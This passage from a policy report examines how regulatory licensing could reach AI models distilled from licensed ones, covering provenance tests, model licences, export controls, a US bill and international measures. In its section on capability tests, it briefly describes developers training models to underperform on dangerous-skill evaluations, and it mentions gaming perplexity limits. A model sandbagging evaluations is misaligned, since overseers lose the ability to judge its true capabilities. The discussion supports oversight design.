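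Detection is also largely untested on students with more than one teacher. Rawat and colleagues assume that a student had at most one teacher from their list. They don't know which model their test would identify if one teacher wrote the data and another reworded it. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) offers a statistical method that returns a set of likely sources. When two of 50 candidates were related to the model, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. But the method detects models built from other models' weights, and students trained on outputs may be harder to trace.

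A second-generation student learns from text written by another student, so it would probably inherit a fainter watermark. The inspector might have to prove each distillation step separately. If a test detects 79% of students at each step and the two results are independent, it would establish both steps only 62% of the time. The GPT-OSS result also suggests that a test may identify a more recent relative instead of the original teacher.

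### False alarms when screening many models

Suppose an authority screens 500 models, five of which are distilled from a licensed model. A test with perfect detection and a 2% false-alarm rate would flag all five, along with about ten of the other 495. Only about one in three flagged models would therefore be distilled. The table applies the same calculation to other published results.

| Test | Detection | False alarms | Distilled models flagged | Innocent models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is distilled |
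|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Du | 100% | 2% | 5 | 9.9 | 34% |
| Chang and colleagues, one-token key | 79% | 0.1% | 4.0 | 0.5 | 89% |
| Chang and colleagues, three-token key | 45% | 0.1% | 2.3 | 0.5 | 82% |
| Rawat and colleagues, teacher new to the test | 68% | 26% | 3.4 | 130 | 3% |

For screening, a low false-alarm rate therefore matters more than perfect detection. The calculation optimistically assumes that the tests would perform as well on commercial models as they did in the laboratory.

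A test is more informative when the authority already has a reason to suspect one model. A hit multiplies the odds of guilt by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 50 for a test with perfect detection and 2% false alarms. In the screening example, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 2. If account records had already put the odds of distillation at 1 to 1, the same hit would raise them to 50 to 1. A second test helps only if its mistakes have different causes. If the same web text can cause false alarms in both tests, they will often wrongly flag the same model.

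### AI text on the open web

Developers that train on web pages also train on the chatbot replies people have posted there, as DeepSeek acknowledged about R1. A provenance test can at best show that a model learned from a teacher's text, not whether the developer bought that text through false accounts or found it on public websites.

Watermarks don't solve this problem, because text keeps its mark when someone posts it. The commercial watermarks that regulators encouraged will gradually spread through the web, and future models may inherit traces of several of them. Chang and colleagues' test was weak when 10% of the data was marked, which is reassuring here because a small share of marked text may not lead to a false accusation. But their student models trained on only 1,900 examples. A pretraining set can contain billions of marked tokens even if they are a tiny share of it, and the experiments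 don't show what effect that would have.

The spread of AI text also makes it harder to find undistilled models for comparison. For their controlled experiment, Rawat and colleagues looked for teachers and students from different American companies, because they thought legal constraints made earlier distillation between them less likely. But 14 of the 19 pairs included one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and the researchers acknowledge that earlier distillation is harder to rule out for those. Opposing lawyers would attack such a comparison. A fairer one would use models whose developers collected web text at about the same time as the suspect model's developer and can document the rest of their data.

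### What the tests could prove in a licensing dispute

If an authority accuses a company of training an unlicensed model on a licensed one's outputs, current tests could justify opening an investigation and asking for training records. These steps require only a reasonable suspicion, and the records can clear an innocent company.

American civil cases usually require a claimant to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. Detecting a watermark at a 0.1% false-alarm rate could meet that standard on the narrow question of whether the model learned from the teacher's text, especially if account records pointed to the same company. The authority would also need results from suitable control models, and the provider should have deposited its watermark key with a neutral body before the dispute. Otherwise the provider could try many keys and report only the one that happened to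 match, which would make the calculated *p* meaningless.

A positive provenance test would be much weaker evidence that the company had obtained a substantial part of the teacher's ability than that it had distilled the teacher at all. In one of Rawat and colleagues' experiments, the true teacher could be identified after the student had trained on just 32 examples. If a licence were required only for substantial distillation, the authority would also need training records or capability tests. For a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a provenance test could support other evidence but not replace it.

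A company could not use a negative result to prove its innocence. The tests miss student models that trained on reworded text, on unmarked output from a teacher, or on a teacher's scores. An inspector may also have asked the model about the wrong subject.

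## Can a licence bind models distilled from the licensed one?

Several developers have written model licences meant to cover any model trained on the licensed model's outputs. These terms can bind people who accepted the licence, but outputs easily reach people who didn't. A statute can bind people without their acceptance, but the measures that the United States took or considered in 2026 mostly target foreign companies for how they obtain outputs or computing power, and none applies the licensed model's conditions to models distilled from it.

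### Model licences that mention distillation

The OpenRAIL licences appeared in 2022 with models such as BLOOM and Stable Diffusion. They let anyone use and modify a model, except for listed harmful purposes. Users could otherwise avoid these restrictions by training a second model to imitate the first, so the licences define derivatives broadly. In a copy of the wording on blob42.xyz, derivatives include any model created by transferring patterns of the original's "weights, parameters, activations or output" so that the new model performs similarly, with distillation given as an example.

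Google uses almost the same definition for Gemma, its family of open-weight models. In the *Gemma Terms of Use*, "Model Derivatives" include models trained on synthetic data generated by Gemma to perform similarly to Gemma. According to a Gemma forum reply in *How are you handling Gemma’s license for commercial apps?*, anyone who redistributes the models must hold recipients to Google's use restrictions, give them a copy of the terms and mark any files they modify.

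Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade people to use the models' outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta began to allow this with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, on condition that the name of any released model trained on Llama's outputs begins with "Llama". DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence, with a notice that expressly allows distillation.

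| Model licence | Training a student on outputs | Duty on the student's developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL | Allowed | Pass on the use restrictions |
| Gemma | Allowed | Pass on the use restrictions, terms and notices |
| Llama 2 and 3 | Forbidden, except for Llama models | Not applicable |
| Llama 3.1 to 4 | Allowed | Begin the student's name with "Llama" |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Allowed | None |

Some of these clauses are still in use. Google's Gemma terms of 24 March 2025 contain the same definition, as do its *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*. Meta kept the naming rule for Llama 4 in April 2025. But for a newer Gemma model, NVIDIA lists both the Gemma terms and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which does not mention distillation, without making clear which governs. DeepSeek has already moved towards permissive licensing from an earlier model licence that used the OpenRAIL definition.

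Compliance can be loose even when a model's origin is obvious. DeepSeek built two of its distilled R1 models on Llama base models, so Meta's licence requires their names to begin with "Llama", but DeepSeek called them "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama".

### Where the chain breaks

Open-source software licences can bind people who never agreed to them because copyright supports them. Anyone who copies a program needs the owner's permission, and the licence is usually the only permission on offer, so someone who ignores its conditions is infringing copyright. A model licence may work the same way for a person who copies the weights, if copyright protects weights at all. It doesn't work that way for a distilled student, which contains no copy of the teacher's weights and learned from text that probably nobody owns, so the licence is only a contract for the student's developer.

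Suppose a university runs Gemma on its own computers and posts 100,000 of Gemma's replies online. A start-up downloads the replies, uses them to train a student model to perform like Gemma, and sells that model. A games studio then trains its own model on the replies of the start-up's model.

The university accepted Google's terms when it used Gemma, but it probably did not break them by posting the replies. Google states that outputs are not themselves Model Derivatives, so the university had no duty to attach the terms to its dataset. The start-up's model fits the definition of a Model Derivative, but the start-up never agreed to the terms.

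The studio is even further removed from Gemma. Google's definition covers a model made from Gemma's output, but the studio used the output of a different model. Even if the start-up had accepted Google's terms and passed them on, the studio could argue that its own model was not a derivative. Google could reply that the model was a "work based on Gemma", a phrase Google doesn't define. Meta's naming rule has the same weakness, because it covers Llama's outputs but not the outputs of models distilled from Llama.

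Google could require people to attach its terms to any outputs they publish. This would burden someone who posts a letter that Gemma drafted, and the terms would be lost as soon as another person copied the text without them. A developer that later collected the copy could not tell where the text came from.

Even a clause that bound every descendant would pass on only the terms of the model licence, which in Gemma's case are mainly a list of prohibited uses. The conditions of a regulatory licence, such as reporting incidents or guarding the weights, would apply to distilled models only if the authority made the licensed developer write them into its contracts. The developer would then have to enforce public rules against its own customers, and could not enforce them against anyone it had no contract with.

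### Export controls

American law already controls some foreign-made products through the foreign direct product rule, part of the Commerce Department's export regulations. The rule requires an export licence (the department's permission to supply an item to a particular destination or customer) for certain goods made entirely outside the United States. Roughly, it covers goods going to a specified country or company if they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or come from a factory whose major equipment is. In 2020 the department used the rule to cut Huawei off from chips that Taiwanese factories made with American tools.

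A Chinese model trained on Claude's replies is also a foreign product made with American help, but the existing rule almost certainly doesn't cover it. The regulations define a direct product as the immediate result of using the technology or software. The distiller has only the text the teacher model returned, not its software. For the rule to apply, that text would have to count as controlled technology, which broadly means information needed to make or use a controlled item. Text such as a worked answer to an algebra problem hardly meets that definition.

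The regulations also cover foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content by value, usually 25% for goods going to China. In the earlier example, the company paid at most $125,000 for the teacher's replies and $6.3 million to pretrain its student. Even if the replies counted as controlled content, they would make up about 2% of the total cost.

The department could write a new rule. In January 2025 it issued one that controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and extended the direct product rule to such models when developers trained them abroad on American chips. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind this framework. The rule depended on chips and training compute, so it would not have covered the student in the example. A rule that depended on training data would require proof that the student was distilled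 from the licensed model, which current tests often can't provide. A developer could also avoid such a rule by releasing the student's weights to everyone, because the export regulations generally don't cover published software and technology.

Controls on computing power do not depend on whether a model was distilled from a licensed one. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that uses licences to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Anonymous sources told the newspaper that Moonshot could need a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost that access completely. They also said that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was late partly because American defences against distillation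 had improved.

These accounts suggest that the two kinds of restriction reinforce each other, at least for very large models. GLM-5.5 was to have about 3 trillion parameters, but Z.ai was still able to release GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, that same week. The rule would hardly affect a developer that only wants to fine-tune a small student, because that takes so little computing power.

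### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy set out the administration's position in NSTM-4, a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* lists four commitments. The government would share information with AI companies about distillation campaigns, help the companies coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

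NSTM-4 forbids nothing and sets no penalties, so it can't bind a student model or its developer. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) compared NSTM-4's commitments to the ineffective measures the United States used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft, and was disappointed that it did not mention chip exports. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, also called for action on chips, as well as specific accountability mechanisms.

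The administration has since done more on information sharing and defence than on accountability. GovExec (2026) reports that a presidential memo in June told the defence secretary and the director of the NSA to work with companies to protect their models from theft and copying. September's joint advisory, which named six Chinese developers, partly fulfilled the promise to share information. The November rule on overseas computing power partly addresses the criticism about chips.

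On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Literal watermarks would be strong evidence of distillation, but Anthropic did not announce its text watermark until August, so Bessent may have meant another company's watermark or only a resemblance in phrasing.

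### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress has considered a more forceful response in H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It would create a legal category, the "model extraction attack", for extracting a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

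1. It gets around technical, contractual or other access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
3. It violates terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs or interactions to develop another model.

Officials could infer the purpose from signs such as the volume of queries, coordination between accounts, a focus on particular skills, or timing that matches another model's development. Providers use much the same signs to detect distillation. Training that complies with the provider's terms, or that the provider expressly permits, would not count as an attack.

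The government would have 180 days to assess which foreign "entities of concern" had carried out such attacks or supplied fraudulent accounts for them. It would then publish an AI Model Extraction Attackers List, and two kinds of penalty could follow.

Anyone supplying certain American goods or technology to a foreign organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List needs an export licence. A committee of agencies would have to vote on whether to add the attackers and any affiliate they own at least half of. The vote would be required only for attacks identified after the initial assessment, so companies accused of past campaigns would have a chance to stop. The President could also block the property of listed entities under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), including for past attacks. An American who wilfully dealt with a blocked company could face up to 20 years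 in prison.

The bill allows the President to impose blocking sanctions but does not require it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* calls this discretion useful, because the government can offer to withhold sanctions if a developer ends its distillation campaigns. Sokhansanj is less hopeful that sanctions would stop distillation, and thinks they may work better as punishment or foreign policy.

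Z.ai's experience supports his doubts about the Entity List. An earlier Just Security article noted that the Commerce Department added the company to the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. American agencies allege that it still took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, and it has continued to release models. Listed Chinese companies have also created unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, which is why the bill's language about affiliates matters.

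H.R. 8283 would reach further than a contract because it would allow sanctions against a Chinese developer that directed a reseller's campaign, even if the developer had never accepted the provider's terms. But the bill would not cover a company that only downloaded replies someone else had posted, since it neither queried the model nor directed the querying. It would also exclude most second-generation students. Once a Chinese developer has released a student's weights, a company that distils from that student isn't extracting anything from a closed American model. Just Security cites research finding that capabilities spread this way among Chinese developers, and that controls on particular companies can't easily reach them.

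The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to none, according to the bill tracker The Lobby (*Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In June, Huizenga offered the bill again as an amendment, apparently to attach it to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). This version puts the Commerce Department, instead of the State Department, in charge of the assessment and the public list. The House and Senate were still reconciling their defence bills in October (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass H.R. 8283 (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

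A narrower House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models.

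### When terms of service become public law

The third condition in H.R. 8283 has attracted the most criticism, because it lets private companies decide what the government may punish. Maldonado objects that terms of service differ between providers, change often and forbid many things that pose little risk to security. She wants Congress to allow punishment only where there is both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities. Fedasiuk also wants the government to punish fraud rather than distillation itself. He considers distillation impossible to ban because any legitimate customer can use a model's replies as training data.

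The bill's definition of an entity of concern makes this problem worse. It includes companies based in China or Russia and any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack. Suppose a Brazilian hospital openly uses Grok to label letters for training a small sorting model, without the permission that SpaceXSI requires. The hospital could qualify for the public list and for sanctions. An American hospital that did the same would not, because the bill covers only foreigners.

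The government would be unlikely to sanction a hospital, and the bill requires terms that specifically prohibit training. But only officials' restraint would prevent such cases. Removing the third condition would weaken the bill only slightly, since the campaigns Anthropic reported relied on fraudulent accounts and would satisfy the second. Congress would also need to remove the word "contractual" from the first condition. Otherwise a provider could describe its ban on training as a contractual access control and bring the same conduct back within the definition.

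Maldonado's other main concern is the evidence behind the public list. Officials would probably build the list from AI companies' own disclosures, and she wants them to publish a summary of the evidence for each name. The bill protects the companies' confidential information but does not require such a summary. The timing errors in the September advisory show why outsiders should be able to check the evidence.

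### A precedent from nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency has a system in which obligations carry over from one generation of material to the next. INFCIRC/66, its safeguards document from the 1960s, covers nuclear material supplied under an agreement with the Agency and material produced in or by the use of safeguarded material. If a country puts safeguarded uranium in a reactor, the plutonium that forms comes under safeguards too. If the country makes fuel from that plutonium and produces more, the new plutonium is also covered, without a new contract at each step.

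A similar rule for AI would attach the conditions of a teacher model's regulatory licence to every distilled descendant. It would cover the start-up and the games studio in the Gemma example, even though neither accepted any terms.

The comparison fails because nuclear material is scarce and measurable, while people can copy a model's replies without trace. If a plant begins with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 10 kg and ships 5 kg, an inspector should find about 55 kg. If there are only 52 kg, some is missing. Copying 5 billion tokens of replies removes nothing from the provider's records, and people can store the copy on a thousand computers, so an inspector can't detect the copying by checking for a shortfall.

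INFCIRC/66 also ends obligations when material has been consumed, diluted until it has no relevant nuclear use, or become practically impossible to recover. A country can ask to exempt small quantities, such as up to a kilogram of plutonium and similar materials. An AI rule would need similar limits, or it would cover every model trained on the modern web. But a teacher model can strongly influence a student through a tiny share of the training data, as s1 showed.

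INFCIRC/66 also covers material that a country produces or processes in certain safeguarded facilities, wherever the material came from. This part of the nuclear system is easier to apply to AI. An AI authority could impose duties on any model trained in a supervised data centre, without having to prove which model was the teacher. Such a rule would miss small training runs elsewhere.

### A precedent from plant breeding

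The law on plant breeders' rights has a more precise test of descent. The 1991 Act of the UPOV Convention, the main treaty on these rights, extends a breeder's rights to varieties "essentially derived" from a protected one. A new variety qualifies if it is predominantly derived from the original, can be clearly distinguished from it, and has the same essential characteristics except for differences caused by the derivation.

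For example, someone might find a mutant of a protected red rose that is identical except for its white flowers. They can use the red rose for breeding without permission, but they need permission from the red rose's breeder to sell the white one. Applied to AI, this rule would let anyone experiment with distillation and require permission only to release a student close enough to its teacher.

The treaty also counts a variety as derived if it comes from an intermediate variety that was itself predominantly derived from the original. Only the breeder of the original holds the rights, so the number of permissions needed doesn't grow with each generation. New York's abandoned distillation clause, by contrast, did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model.

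The word "predominantly" is hard to apply to AI models. In the earlier example, the student trained on 3,000 times as much ordinary text as teacher replies. By that measure it is not predominantly derived from the teacher, even if the teacher supplied the ability that most worries a regulator. A student may also have learned from several teachers, none of which predominates. A law that relied on resemblance instead could cover a model that had reached the same ability independently.

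A plant also carries evidence of its ancestry in its DNA, so a laboratory can compare the white rose with the red one. A student model has no such record of the text it learned from, and a developer can defeat current tests by rewording the teacher's text before training.

Breeders' rights also serve a different purpose from a regulatory licence. They are private property, so a breeder can sell permission to anyone, but a safety authority would not want a developer to sell exemptions from safety conditions. Sokhansanj opposes new property rights in model outputs because they would protect AI companies' interests more than the public's. A legislature could use the treaty's test of descent and give the resulting powers to a public authority, but descent would still be hard to prove.

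### The student, its developer and its hosts

A law that "binds the student" binds whoever holds a copy of the model, because a model can't have legal duties. Breeders' rights work the same way. An advantage of this approach is that the duties survive when a developer sells the model or goes out of business. But the holders of an open-weight student could include thousands of people who downloaded it and don't know which models it learned from.

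The developer is a better target for most licence conditions. It knows which teachers it used, has the training records, and can test the student and add safeguards before release. An authority could also require it to disclose its teachers, and punish a false declaration, without first having to prove from the finished model which teachers it was distilled from. But a developer in another country is hard to reach. Sanctions put pressure on it but don't make it test anything, and it can't recall weights it has already published.

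Hosts and business users are often easier to reach. An American cloud company can refuse to run a named model or stop serving it to customers. It could recognise exact copies by comparing file hashes. Compressing the weights or training the model slightly further would change the hash, so the host would need additional tests to recognise altered versions. Someone running a small student model on a private computer would not need a host.

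Rules for hosts also burden people who had nothing to do with the distillation. Just Security warns that full blocking sanctions would affect payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise hard questions for American companies whose products use Chinese open-weight models. Sanctions also face a legal obstacle, because IEEPA does not let the President restrict the exchange of "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they blocked parts of an order against TikTok, and a company that used freely published weights could make a similar argument. Just Security recommends that the government give companies time to wind down their dealings and issue general licences that would allow specified uses to continue.

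## How could an international licensing regime cover distilled models?

An international regime could try to bring distilled models under regulatory licensing in five ways: testing what models can do, putting duties on the teacher model's developer, inspecting training data, lowering the compute threshold, or controlling who publishes and hosts the finished model. Capability tests have the best chance of identifying a dangerous student model, whatever its training history. But none of these measures can recall a model once its weights are public.

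The student from the earlier worked example has 70 billion parameters, took 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to pretrain, and learned from 5 billion tokens of replies by a teacher trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Suppose the regime's members require a regulatory licence for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the student's developer is in a country that has not joined. The developer buys the replies through resellers, trains the student and publishes the weights.

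| Measure | Who must comply | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Developers of any model that might score above a set limit | Performance on dangerous tasks, with safeguards removed |
| Duties on the teacher's developer | Licensed developers, and the companies that resell or host their models | Customer records, and how quickly the provider notices a simulated campaign |
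| Declared training data | Developers above a minimum size | Stored datasets, purchase records and training logs |
| Lower compute threshold | Developers of many more, smaller models | Use of chips in data centres |
| Release and hosting controls | Anyone who publishes, hosts or sells access to a model | Whether restricted models are still on offer |

### Licensing by tested capability

An authority could require a licence for any model that scores above a limit on tests of dangerous skills. Suppose the limit were 30% on ExploitBench, the test of exploiting software flaws. In OpenAI's distillation experiment, the student trained on full reasoning traces scored 36.0% when it could reason at length but 13.6% with a small token allowance, so it would need a licence only if inspectors let it reason at length. The rules would therefore have to specify how much computing power a model gets during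 the test, ideally about as much as a serious attacker could afford.

A developer that wants to avoid a licence could train its model to do badly on the tests. Suppressed abilities often return after a little fine-tuning, so inspectors should fine-tune a copy on similar tasks before they test it. This requires the weights, which a member state can order its own developers to provide. The developer in the test case has no obligations to the regime, so inspectors get the student's weights only when the public does. They can then warn hosts and businesses, but people who want to misuse the model already have it.

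Testing every small model would be expensive for developers and for the authority. Maldonado calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. A cheap first test that a start-up can run on its own computers would reduce the burden, because only models that do well on it would need full testing. The first test would need some questions on cyberattacks and biology, because a student model specialised in either may be mediocre at everything else.

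### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed limits based partly on a simpler measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), its chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower values mean better predictions. Perplexity equals *e*<sup>*L*</sup>, where *L* is the model's average next-token loss on the text, also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

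Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, and would require proof of adequate safeguards before each step. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They propose an agreement between developers, but a licensing authority could use the same measure.

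Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but said that a limit based on it would have drawbacks that other rules would need to offset. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic is concerned that limiting pretraining would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the time to find better ways to train models. Developers measure loss after pretraining, so it doesn't reflect anything a model learns later.

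This is a serious problem for regulating student models, because most distillation also happens after pretraining. The student in the test case would have the same pretraining loss as an identical model that never saw the teacher's replies. Measuring the finished student's loss instead would not help much. Fine-tuning on a chatbot's answers can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the student might even look less capable.

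Distillation during pretraining would have only a slight measurable effect on a student. In *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, Garg (2026) trained a 135-million-parameter network to match a teacher's predictions. An improved method lowered the loss by 0.025 more than standard distillation did. This extra reduction was 1.45 times the reduction from standard distillation, which implies that standard distillation lowered the loss by only about 0.017. The effect may differ in larger models, and this kind of training needs the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders seldom have.

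Models with similar pretraining loss can differ substantially in capability. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

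Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same thing across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A limit on perplexity might therefore at most halve the rate of progress, though Ivanov doubts the result necessarily applies to closed models. He did not separate distillation from other later training, so his figures don't show how much of the 6.9 points came from distillation.

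Perplexity also needs careful measurement because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a text into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, and another into 1,700 tokens with an average loss of 0.60. The second model has a lower loss per token, but its total loss is 1,020 against 910, so it predicted the text less well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raised this problem because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. An inspector can correct for it by dividing the total loss by the text's length in characters.

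Deliberate cheating is harder to correct. A model that never writes the letter "z" has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* to argue that technical auditors would have to read a developer's training code and data. They still support the proposal as part of a wider set of limits.

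A perplexity limit could still affect distilled models indirectly. If the leading developers stopped at a given level, nobody could distil from the stronger models they would otherwise have built. But developers outside the agreement could keep improving their distilled models by other means, and would gradually catch up with the companies that had stopped.

### Duties on the teacher's developer

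A regulatory licence for the teacher model could require its developer to verify customers' identities, limit bulk access, protect reasoning traces and report suspected distillation. The regime can enforce these duties even if the distiller is in another country, because the teacher's developer is in a member state. Cloud platforms and routing services would need to have the same duties, since they often see more of a customer's activity than the developer does.

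Limits on volume would not stop the developer in the test case. It needs 5 billion tokens, and Anthropic says the campaign it linked to Alibaba used almost 25,000 accounts. Split across that many accounts, the total is about 200,000 tokens each, or eight to 20 exchanges at Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. A limit low enough to stop the developer would make the model almost useless to an ordinary programmer.

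Identity checks would do more to hinder distillation, because they make each extra account harder to open. An inspector could test them by opening accounts under invented names, sending requests that resemble a distillation campaign, and recording how long the provider takes to intervene. This measures the provider's defences better than a count of banned accounts. The checks would exclude some legitimate customers, such as students and researchers without company documents or a credit card. An authority could let universities vouch for their own researchers, though a distiller might recruit one of them.

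A delay before release would give stronger protection for a while. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, so requiring developers to wait six months before selling access would hold back unauthorised student models for about as long. Every honest customer would also have to wait. Larsen and colleagues note that such delays also build up unreleased capability, which could spread quickly when the delay ends.

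If licences are required only for models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, their conditions may not apply to many of the models that distillers want. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). Anthropic would have no licence conditions to meet for the models below the threshold. A distiller can also switch to an open-weight teacher, which has no customer records to inspect.

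### Declaring and auditing training data

Members could require developers to declare which models' outputs they trained on and to keep the data for inspection. An inspector would compare the declaration with purchase records, stored datasets and training logs. The inspector could also repeat part of the training from a saved copy of the model and check that the weights change as the logs show. The match would be approximate, because large training runs are hard to reproduce exactly. Repeating all the fine-tuning for the student in the test case would take 2.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or about four days on 16 chips that each perform about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second.

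The easiest way to evade the rule is to buy the data from a supplier that lies about where the data came from. If the supplier has reworded a teacher model's replies, current provenance tests will probably miss them, and the developer can claim that it believed human experts wrote the data. An authority would therefore have to inspect data suppliers too, and many may be outside the regime. The student model's developer is also outside the regime, so it would file a declaration only if it wanted to sell the model in a member state.

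The burden on small developers depends on how much of their training data they must trace. Nobody can identify every chatbot reply in a collection of web pages, so a workable form would ask only about outputs that the developer generated, bought or knowingly selected. A university group could complete such a form in an hour. Larger companies may object more strongly, because a precise list of their data could help their competitors or help authors sue them for copyright infringement.

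### Lowering the compute threshold

McCandlish also said that, since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for large developers. He thinks 10<sup>26</sup> misses some capable models, and that training compute has become a less reliable indicator of which models are at the frontier because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so the recommendation doesn't simply serve its commercial interests. But this threshold would still not cover the student model in the test case.

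A threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cover the student model. It would also cover an ordinary model with 12 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, whether or not that model was distilled. The student's developer could avoid the threshold by fine-tuning someone else's open-weight model instead of pretraining its own. If the authority counts only the compute the developer used, it would have to lower the threshold to about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to cover that fine-tuning. A university group with 16 chips can use that much compute in two days.

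Chip inspections become less useful as the threshold falls. Pretraining the student at the same assumed speed would take 2,000 chips about three months, which an inspector with access to data centres might notice. A four-day run on sixteen chips would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary business use.

Anthropic's disclosure also affects proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, says the compute figure includes training done after pretraining. It discusses Plan A, under which developers could safely publish better training methods because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model takes less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, unmonitored smaller clusters may soon be large enough to use those methods. A reply points out that Anthropic's figure covers only "most" of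 its models, so its strongest ones may have used more. Distillation makes the problem worse, because a student can reach part of a frontier model's ability on a cluster much smaller than the teacher needed.

### Controlling release and hosting

A regime could control only what happens to a model after training, regardless of how developers trained it. Member states would require companies to hold a licence to publish, host or sell access to any model above a capability limit. In the test case, inspectors would download the student model, test it and put it on a restricted list. Large hosting sites and cloud companies in member states would then remove it.

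These controls could greatly reduce commercial use, because a bank or hospital is unlikely to build a product on a model it can't legally host. They would do much less to stop criminals. The student's weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 35 gigabytes after heavy compression, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Sites outside the regime could keep offering the file, and users could share it directly. Inspectors would also have to retest slightly altered copies.

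Researchers would lose access to some of the models they most need to study, unless the regime let approved laboratories keep copies. Hosts might also remove harmless models to avoid large fines. A small developer whose model was removed this way would need a quick appeal and a published reason for the decision.

Member states can do more about models from their own developers, because they can require a test before the weights become public. This rule would be simple to enforce against an established company, which has an address and assets. If the student model's developer were in a member state, the rule would be the most effective measure in this group, because it takes effect before release, which is irreversible.

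### Reaching countries outside the regime

The test case assumes that some country stays out of the regime, which members could penalise through trade. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify countries, instead of individual companies, for meeting shared standards of AI oversight. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

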